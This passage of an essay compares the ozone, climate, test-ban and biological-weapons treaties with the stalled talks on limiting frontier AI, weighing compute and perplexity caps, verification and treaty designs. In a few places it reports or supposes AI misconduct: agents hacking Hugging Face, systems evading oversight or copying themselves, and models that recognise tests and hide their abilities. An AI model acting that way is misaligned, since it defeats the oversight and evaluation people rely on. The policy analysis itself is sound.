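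Grundmann accepts that the assessments gave the controls scientific legitimacy but doubts that the science brought them about. He gives more weight to publicity. Winfried Lang, an Austrian negotiator, recalled that the American delegation kept in constant touch with the media to raise public expectations and so move the reluctant Europeans. In the weeks before the Montreal conference, the *New York Times* alone published eight articles on the subject, while Grundmann found only two in the German press. American campaigners in Britain won television interviews and prompted questions in Parliament, and in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. The request shows that the campaign annoyed ministers but is not evidence that it persuaded them, since Britain was still resisting strict controls that summer.

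Grundmann argues more broadly that scientific consensus does not lead directly to action. Governments limited CFCs while the science was uncertain, and the much larger consensus on climate has produced weaker results. Benedick disagrees, calling an accepted common body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution" among governments whose positions had seemed irreconcilable. The two views are closer than they seem, because a shared assessment can help negotiators even if it doesn't prove that the danger is real. The data that governments shared in 1987 included an agreed account of how much was still unknown, and the American delegation, on Benedick's instructions, avoided exaggerating the science.

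### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, has done most to define the kind of event that might move governments, which he calls a "potential focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, restates his definition. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of harm to a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will change policy, and many do not.

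Some crises lead to new laws. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings draw great attention but seldom change American law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The opportunity for change usually lasts only while the public and the media are still focused on the disaster and the recovery. Laws that do pass may only send more money to existing programmes, which is roughly what Congress did for biodefence after the anthrax letters.

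The ozone hole fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly, because the seasonal loss had been growing for years and had no known victims when the news broke. According to Grundmann, the image of a hole became dominant only in 1986, replacing the earlier image of a fabric slowly wearing thin. He nevertheless thinks the hole focused policymakers' attention because nobody had expected it. Climate change has many familiar symbols, from smoking chimneys to polar bears, but none is surprising.

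Birkland developed his idea mainly from disasters and the laws that followed them within one country. A treaty is harder because several governments have to respond to the same event in compatible ways. Birkland (2018) is more cautious than many who borrow the idea. He calls it appealing to think events hasten good policy but says the idea deserves careful consideration. He also says an event gives advocates of a policy more effective arguments. That fits the ozone hole's effect in Washington, where officials already wanted controls and needed help to win. Benedick goes further, describing the Montreal Protocol as preventive action rather than a response to harmful events.

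### The missile crisis and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis is not one of the nine cases, so it offers a separate check. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive during the crisis. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It entered into force on 10 October, less than a year after the crisis.

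The treaty's timing fits the crisis explanation, but its main terms were older than the crisis. The three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty covering the same three environments, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it did not ban underground tests. The hardest dispute was over how many inspections on Soviet soil an underground ban would need. The 1963 treaty avoided that dispute by leaving underground tests out.

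The other conditions were also in place. Western and Soviet-bloc scientists had met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed on how a network of stations could detect explosions. The three powers finished the text among themselves in Moscow in less than two weeks, and other countries could only decide whether to sign. France and China refused. Each side gave up little, because it could detect tests in the air without entering the other's territory, and both kept testing underground for decades. The test ban therefore isn't evidence that a crisis is enough, but it suggests that a crisis can speed up an agreement when a draft already exists and the parties have to give up little.

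Alarm without the other conditions produced much less after 1945. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, finds that between 1944 and 1951 the atomic bomb and the sense of crisis it created led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations, would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance.

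According to another work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. By then both had an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

### Incentives and small groups

No court or police force enforces treaties. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty therefore lasts only if its members do better by staying in than by leaving, and if they would carry out any punishment they threaten.

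A simple model in the same spirit, with invented numbers, has 100 states that each decide whether to restrain themselves. As in the earlier two-state example, a state that restrains itself loses 3 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If two states restrain themselves, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If one of them leaves, the other would get −1 by continuing, so it stops too and both get 0. Neither therefore has a reason to leave. A third member would have a reason, because the other two would carry on without it, and it would save 3 and lose only 2. The stable treaty therefore has two members, although each of the 100 states would get 197 if they all took part.

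If a state's restraint is worth only 0.032 to each state, it takes 94 states to cover the cost of 3, since 94 × 0.032 = 3.008. The treaty is stable with 94 members, but each gains only 0.008. Even if all 100 states joined, each would gain only 0.2. In this model, the more there is to gain from a treaty, the fewer states join it.

*A Theory of International Co-operation* reaches a similar result with a more general model. Depending on the problem, full cooperation may fail with as few as three countries or succeed with as many as 200. Cooperation among all 200 lasts only if the gains from it are small.

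FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* tests this theory on real treaties. Its best example of a treaty among a small group is the 1911 fur seal treaty between the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada. Hunters at sea had nearly wiped out the North Pacific seals. The treaty banned hunting at sea and compensated Japan and Canada with a share of the skins taken on land. Officials could board and search suspect ships. Any member could end the treaty if a violation went unremedied, and the return to unrestricted hunting would have hurt everyone.

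The Montreal Protocol looks like an exception because many countries accepted strict limits. FAO argues that the limits were worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, so the treaty may have achieved little more than states would have done without it. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded the opposite.

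The projections Sunstein reported support Swanson and Mason, because American cuts alone would have done almost nothing to reduce ozone loss by 2100. The treaty's trade restrictions also changed the incentives. In the 100-state example, a state would gain less by leaving if the members then refused to trade with it.

Industry structure also helped. Five chemical companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and American producers wanted their European rivals to face the limits they already faced themselves. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, grants that regulation pushed companies to innovate but argues that the usual emphasis on governments overlooks the power companies gained by controlling the technology. This makes it harder to separate low cost from great-power deals as explanations, since a few companies could strongly influence the cost of compliance.

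When every government must consent, the least ambitious one sets the level of ambition. The political scientist David Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, therefore recommended limiting the most important agreements to the countries that matter most. Falkner (2015) lists several others who have argued for such clubs of countries, including the economist William Nordhaus.

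The evidence in the table for this advice is mixed. Small groups of powers settled the biological weapons ban, the Copenhagen Accord and the outline of the Paris Agreement, but only the ban set limits. In the two climate deals, the powers agreed to what each was already willing to do.

Victor would probably object to the table's last column, which treats a non-binding result as a failure. *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (Victor 2016) argues that governments promise less when a promise binds them, because they fear falling short. In European agreements on acid rain and the North Sea, non-binding goals let governments promise more than they were sure of delivering, and regular reviews made them explain any shortfall. Victor thinks the Paris Agreement broke a deadlock for this reason, though he expects deep cuts to need a more integrated treaty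 later. His objection is fair where governments report their results and other governments check them, but it applies less to the AI declarations, because none of them has that kind of review.

### Years from warning to limit

The next table counts from the first widely noticed warning or specific proposal to the first binding limit in force.

| Problem | Starting point | First binding limit in force | Years |
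|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | British proposal, July 1968 | March 1975 | Nearly 7 |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Calls for a halt, 1954 | October 1963 | About 9 |
| Ozone | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | January 1989 | 14½ |
| Climate | Villach statement, October 1985 | February 2005, without the United States or China | 19 |
| Checks on biological weapons | Review conference, September 1991 | None | 35 so far |
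| Frontier AI | Bletchley, November 2023 | None | 3 so far |

The starting points are debatable. Governments tried to ban the production of biological weapons in the 1930s, and counting from then would make the wait for that agreement more than forty years. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* traces American concern about the ozone layer to the debate over supersonic airliners in the early 1970s. Counting from the First World Climate Conference of 1979 adds six years to the wait for a climate agreement. Warnings about AI are also much older than Bletchley. The order of the three older regimes stays the same if each count starts with the first specific proposal, but not if it starts with the first attempt of any kind.

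A longer history of research did not bring earlier agreement. Scientists had studied carbon dioxide's effect on climate for decades before they suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer, yet governments limited CFCs first. Talks could be quick once the key governments were ready. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took nine months, after more than twelve years of argument about whether to act.

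Three years without limits is therefore normal. Three years after the ozone warning, governments had a research plan, and three years after Villach they had the IPCC. AI diplomacy, with its scientific panels and declarations, is at about the same stage. Diplomacy on biological weapons moved faster, and three years after Britain's proposal the United States and the Soviet Union were about to submit identical draft treaties.

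### Nine linked cases

Low cost was present in all four successes and in none of the other five cases. If four "yes" answers were placed at random among the nine cases, the chance that they would all fall on the four successes would be 1 in 126. That figure overstates the evidence for low cost, because the cases are not independent and whoever marked them knew the results. Nine cases would be a small sample even if they were independent.

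The cases belong to three regimes, and within each regime, later talks built on earlier ones. Montreal followed from Vienna and London from Montreal, the four climate conferences form another chain, and the 2001 text was meant to strengthen the 1972 treaty. People also carried ideas from ozone to climate. Benedick recalled that while preparing for Montreal in the summer of 1987, he recommended that the United States propose an international assessment body for climate like the one for ozone. Grundmann argues that the IPCC's architects believed they were applying a lesson from ozone. The climate cases therefore have a "yes" under shared assessment partly because the ozone talks succeeded, so the regimes are not separate experiments.

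The table leaves out some conditions. Victor gives much of the credit for Paris to the French hosts, who had large diplomatic resources and fallback plans, and contrasts them with the Danish hosts of Copenhagen. Tolba's private talks may have mattered as much at Montreal. The table also omits efforts that never produced a text, such as Tolba's request for a climate convention, which led to no negotiations for five years. A "yes" in the table can hide large differences. The biological weapons ban and Kyoto both count as binding, although the first has no inspections and the second left out the largest emitter.

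Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* reports that scientists at a 2011 meeting in Washington concluded that the ozone story could not guide action on greenhouse gases. Victor likewise argues in *Global Warming Gridlock* that most of the lessons policymakers have taken from other environmental problems will not work on climate. Ozone loss and climate change both involve long-lived gases that spread through the whole atmosphere. If ozone is a poor guide to climate despite that similarity, it is probably a weaker guide to AI.

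### AI in the same table

With these cautions, AI can be compared with the other cases. Here "partly" means that governments have taken a real step toward the condition but have not met it.

| | Shared assessment | Focal crisis | Great-power deal | Low cost | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |

China takes part in both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, but the United States now supports neither. Governments therefore had more of a shared assessment of AI in January 2025, when the Safety Report's first edition appeared with American backing, than they have now.

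The incidents of 2026 meet only some parts of Birkland's definition. The Medicare breach was sudden, but Australian officials did not learn of it for about three months. The whole world heard of the weaknesses in encryption at once, but nobody has reported any harm from them. The hack of Hugging Face fits better, but it was followed by a proposal for an alert system, not a binding limit.

The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but not on limits to what either may build. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a wider agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability between them would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

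Low cost was the condition present in every older case in the first count, but it is absent for limits on the most capable models. Developers have no substitute for these models to sell, and neither Washington nor Beijing considers them useless, as American officials considered biological weapons in 1969. Some narrower promises, such as the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons, require states to give up little. The ban that Amodei proposed on using AI to make biological weapons might be another, because the 1972 treaty already forbids states to make them.

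## Why the AI talks have not produced limits

Governments mostly accepted limits in the ozone, climate and biological weapons agreements once these required little sacrifice from the states that mattered. Limits on frontier AI would require a large sacrifice from the United States and China. Negotiators also have not agreed on what quantity to limit and have no reliable way to check it, and companies keep changing the technology while governments talk.

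### No agreed quantity

A tonne of a given CFC did as much damage in 1998 as in 1987, but the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year because developers keep improving their methods and data. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year (an invented rate), then after five years a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would allow a model that would have taken 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> at the start. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concludes that a cap on compute would not pause AI even if governments set it below what developers commonly use.

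Lawmakers have used compute thresholds anyway. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Biden administration required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. The American threshold would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote that December that it had trained them with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that some of them had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models").

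*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than people thought, clusters that nobody monitors may soon be large enough to train one. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the models, not all, so the strongest may have needed more compute.

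OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity instead. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

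Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

The measure is also hard to compare across companies, because they cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.4 on the same word. If the first treats the word as one token and the second splits it in two, their losses per token are 1.4 and 0.7, so the second looks far stronger.

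In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He noted that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different abilities.

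Companies could also game a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would presumably predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so it would seem weaker than it was. They still think such a limit would do some good, though less than other proposals.

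Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the difficulty is more basic. No scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature.

The best reply is that a limit does not need a perfect scale. The Montreal negotiators settled for a provisional figure and agreed to review it at least every four years. AI negotiators could do the same, but two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want compute thresholds revised as often as every couple of months.

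### The value of being ahead

Finke assumes, from current trends, that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. If American companies slowed down by a year and Chinese companies did not, the United States would go from seven months ahead to five months behind. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, so the last step of his plan is to try to coordinate with China.

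China would have the same problem if it slowed down and suspected American laboratories of continuing in secret. Wagman (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too.

Governments also object less to a technology when it is militarily useful. According to Chesterman, many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathised with its defence against Russia, despite widespread fears that such weapons would become normal.

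Wagman replies that neither country benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or build its own successors. In the earlier two-state example, a government that believed this would value the benefit of its own restraint at more than the cost of 3, and would hold back regardless of what its rival did. But officials in both capitals can already see the advantages of a lead, while experts still dispute the danger.

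### No substitute

DuPont accepted controls on CFCs when it had replacements in development, but no AI developer can yet offer the benefits of a more capable model without the risks. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who share that hope expect a delay to cause deaths as well as financial losses.

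*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) partly answers this objection. It proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that would stop dangerous advances but keep today's beneficial uses of AI available, so countries would lose only future gains. That loss would still be large, because companies are spending heavily in expectation of those gains.

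One line of research might eventually lead to a substitute. Finke describes a plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. A treaty could create demand for such systems, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFC substitutes. But American producers had already made significant progress on those substitutes by 1986, while provably safe AI is still a research agenda.

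### Weak verification

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements and concludes that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. Some older arrangements allow intrusive checks. Under the START I treaty on nuclear arms, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Even so, an opposition group, rather than international inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

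The closest equivalent for AI would be tracking chips. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it depends on physical equipment from a few suppliers. But inspectors cannot count better training methods, which are only information.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest checking how companies use their chips. Each company would log every computing job, including its chip hours and details such as the user and the data. It would publish the share of compute it spent on making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66% to 20% and spends 51% on serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

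*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It also shows how far companies will let outsiders publish what they find. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it might help other developers. The United States made a similar objection to biological inspections in 2001. Anthropic had let METR in willingly, and a Chinese evaluator in an American laboratory would face stricter conditions.

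People working on verification reply that the field is young. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that nuclear verification also looked impossible until governments paid for programmes such as Project Vela, an American effort to detect nuclear explosions. The nuclear record is evidence that research helps, but it does not show that AI verification research will be finished before governments need it.

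### Disagreement about catastrophe

Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and tests have not settled the matter. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may not be dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests first deciding which results would convince policymakers to act, such as those from a controlled trial with non-experts, and then designing tests to match.

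Uncertainty about a model's risks lets development continue if governments must prove that the model is dangerous, but it would stop development if developers first had to prove that the model is safe, as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose. American ozone law was closer to the second approach because regulators could act without proving harm.

The Montreal negotiators agreed on cuts before scientists had proved what caused the Antarctic hole, so governments can agree on limits without scientific certainty. Their belief that a risk is serious may matter more. Finke suggests that governments accepted nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. Leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risk from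 AI with that of nuclear war, but they signed as individuals, and neither government has made that comparison.

Some people's views do change. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By September 2026 he saw a stronger case for a pause, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

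### Companies and the old timetable

AI progress appears to be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on its own code, so the figures are weak evidence about other companies. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it studied.

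Negotiators also see the technology late. 机器之心 reported that by early December Anthropic had trained three models, in August, September and November, that it had not released. The reported data put the November model well ahead of anything the company had released. Delegates at a yearly summit would be discussing models that the companies had already surpassed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

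Chesterman adds that a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it, although governments still have strong powers over firms and markets. In his account, technology companies accept regulation in theory but oppose each specific proposal.

However, the ozone treaty was easier to reach because a few companies made most CFCs, and some AI companies are now asking for restraint. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, September 2026) reported that major developers had backed Amodei's call while policymakers struggled to find consensus. Companies cannot easily slow down together on their own, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

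The AI talks may not have stalled, since they have not yet taken longer than the earlier negotiations did. If the first binding limit on AI took as long as the ban on biological weapons, counting from Bletchley, it would come in late 2030. On the ozone timetable it would come in 2038, and on the climate timetable in 2042.

Amodei's fears imply a much shorter deadline. In September 2026 he worried that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, talks moving at a normal pace would be too slow, since even the fastest of the three timetables is more than three years too long. But AI talks could move quickly, as the formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol did, if the main governments changed their minds.

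### A framework convention with listed protocols

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue that a framework convention may be the only practical route to a global AI treaty. The convention would set up permanent bodies, such as a regular conference and a secretariat, to organise talks on later protocols about narrower subjects, such as testing models.

A vague first treaty lets governments join before they know what to limit. This responds to a problem that the scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can control it easily but do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, controlling it has become expensive. A vague treaty might also keep the allies of the United States and the countries aligned with China in one regime instead of two rival regimes.

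The protocols could come too late. Villalobos and Maas compare when earlier conventions and their follow-up agreements entered into force.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol, on modified organisms | 10 years |
| Climate | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources | 21 years |
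| Climate | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

They therefore recommend a hybrid, with firm duties wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by setting detailed rules for transport and leaving liability for later. An AI convention could also list its protocols in advance and make access to members' markets depend on compliance.

This design relies on limits becoming cheaper, or the science becoming clearer, between the two steps. Both happened with ozone. In the climate talks the science improved, but the cost stayed high, and governments did not agree on a treaty by the deadline they had set for Copenhagen. Conditions on market access could change the cost directly, as the Montreal trade bans did, but they would be hard to use against the United States and China, which supply most of the leading models.

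### A treaty that waits for warning signs

Wagman proposes that governments negotiate when to slow or pause AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on signs that AI was nearing a dangerous ability faster than safeguards could keep up. The signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in computing. When one appeared, companies would have to slow or pause specified work before a model acquired the ability.

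Governments would need new data for this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some, including how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a related "conditional" treaty. Its duties would apply above a compute threshold, where auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. The existing network cannot order a pause, and China is not a member.

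These designs rely on something like a focal crisis. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require one, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each required a world war. Under a treaty with warning signs, governments decide beforehand what will count as the crisis, so that they can act before anyone is hurt. Such a treaty is also easy to sign, because it requires little until a sign appears.

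The difficulty comes later, when a model is close to a dangerous ability. That model may also be the most valuable one its developer has ever built, which gives the company and its government a reason to dispute the evidence. Models that recognise tests and hide their abilities would make such disputes more likely.

### A pact without trust

Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. She therefore wants a pact between the United States and China that makes cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that each side prefers to comply. The 2025 proposal for a halt follows the same reasoning. Under it, the two countries would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and bans some research, and inspectors would check the limits by tracking AI chips.

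Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on how much a lead is worth. In the two-state example, a state gained 1 by cheating and risked a penalty of 4. If a secret lead in AI were worth 5, the same penalty would not deter cheating even if inspectors always caught it. Either the penalty would have to be much larger, or the treaty would have to prevent the cheating state from keeping its gain.

Finke describes a design that attempts the second, in which members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. The necessary hardware does not yet exist at scale, and Finke's recommendations assume that members will not have it.

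A pact limiting AI depends on a deal between the great powers and on better verification than anyone now has. In the climate talks, deals between the United States and China committed each side to little more than it already intended to do. The AI channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 would carry warnings of incidents but would not restrict either side.

### Agreements with planned exit terms

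A government may refuse to halt AI development if it cannot see how the halt would end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that sets out the conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most specify only how a single dissatisfied state may leave.

Finke recommends capping training compute for a fixed period. At the start, the members would set up an organisation to work out the conditions for safe development, and they would raise the cap in steps as developers met those conditions. A fixed period alone would not be enough, because companies could prepare for a burst of development on the day the cap ended.

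Any member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. The notice period is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements.

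Planned exit terms are meant to make a restriction easier to agree to by making it temporary. They also need a shared assessment body whose judgement every member will accept when the period ends. Finke's organisation would have a harder task than the ozone experts, who told governments when to tighten limits. It would have to decide when to loosen a cap, while companies pressed for an early end and others, including members that had fallen behind, might want it to stay.

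### The case against analogies

Some scholars distrust lessons drawn from older treaties. Villalobos and Maas argue that proposals for AI institutions rest largely on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies", and so may copy bodies that do not suit AI. In a book that Chesterman reviews, Maas similarly criticizes responses to new technology for relying on "shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions".

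One reason for doubt is that the choice of precedent can decide the conclusion, and anyone can pick one that supports the institution they already wanted. Amodei, who wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, cites the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Wasil and colleagues studied security agreements and emphasise inspection. People who start from ozone tend to recommend protocols, while those who start from climate tend to recommend a scientific panel.

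AI also differs from the older problems in ways that affect negotiations. Chesterman describes climate change as a slow crisis on which governments still struggle to act even though scientists largely agree, whereas AI moves fast and experts have reached no consensus. CFCs had limited uses, but companies sell the same AI model to hospitals, banks and armies. Maas notes that AI could also help officials monitor arms control and environmental treaties.

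The critics also rely on history. Villalobos and Maas base their convention on environmental law and their warning about delay on the record of earlier protocols. Chesterman cites the two world wars to support his claim that institutions need a crisis. The differences the critics list mostly concern the technology, so they are a stronger argument against copying a treaty's technical rules than against using the record of how governments behave. For example, an American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate whatever its subject.

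Finke makes narrower comparisons, matching AI with a different precedent for each feature. The danger resembles that of nuclear and biological weapons, while the income that countries would give up resembles the cost of environmental rules. This makes the comparisons easier to check and shows where no precedent exists, as with the exit terms.
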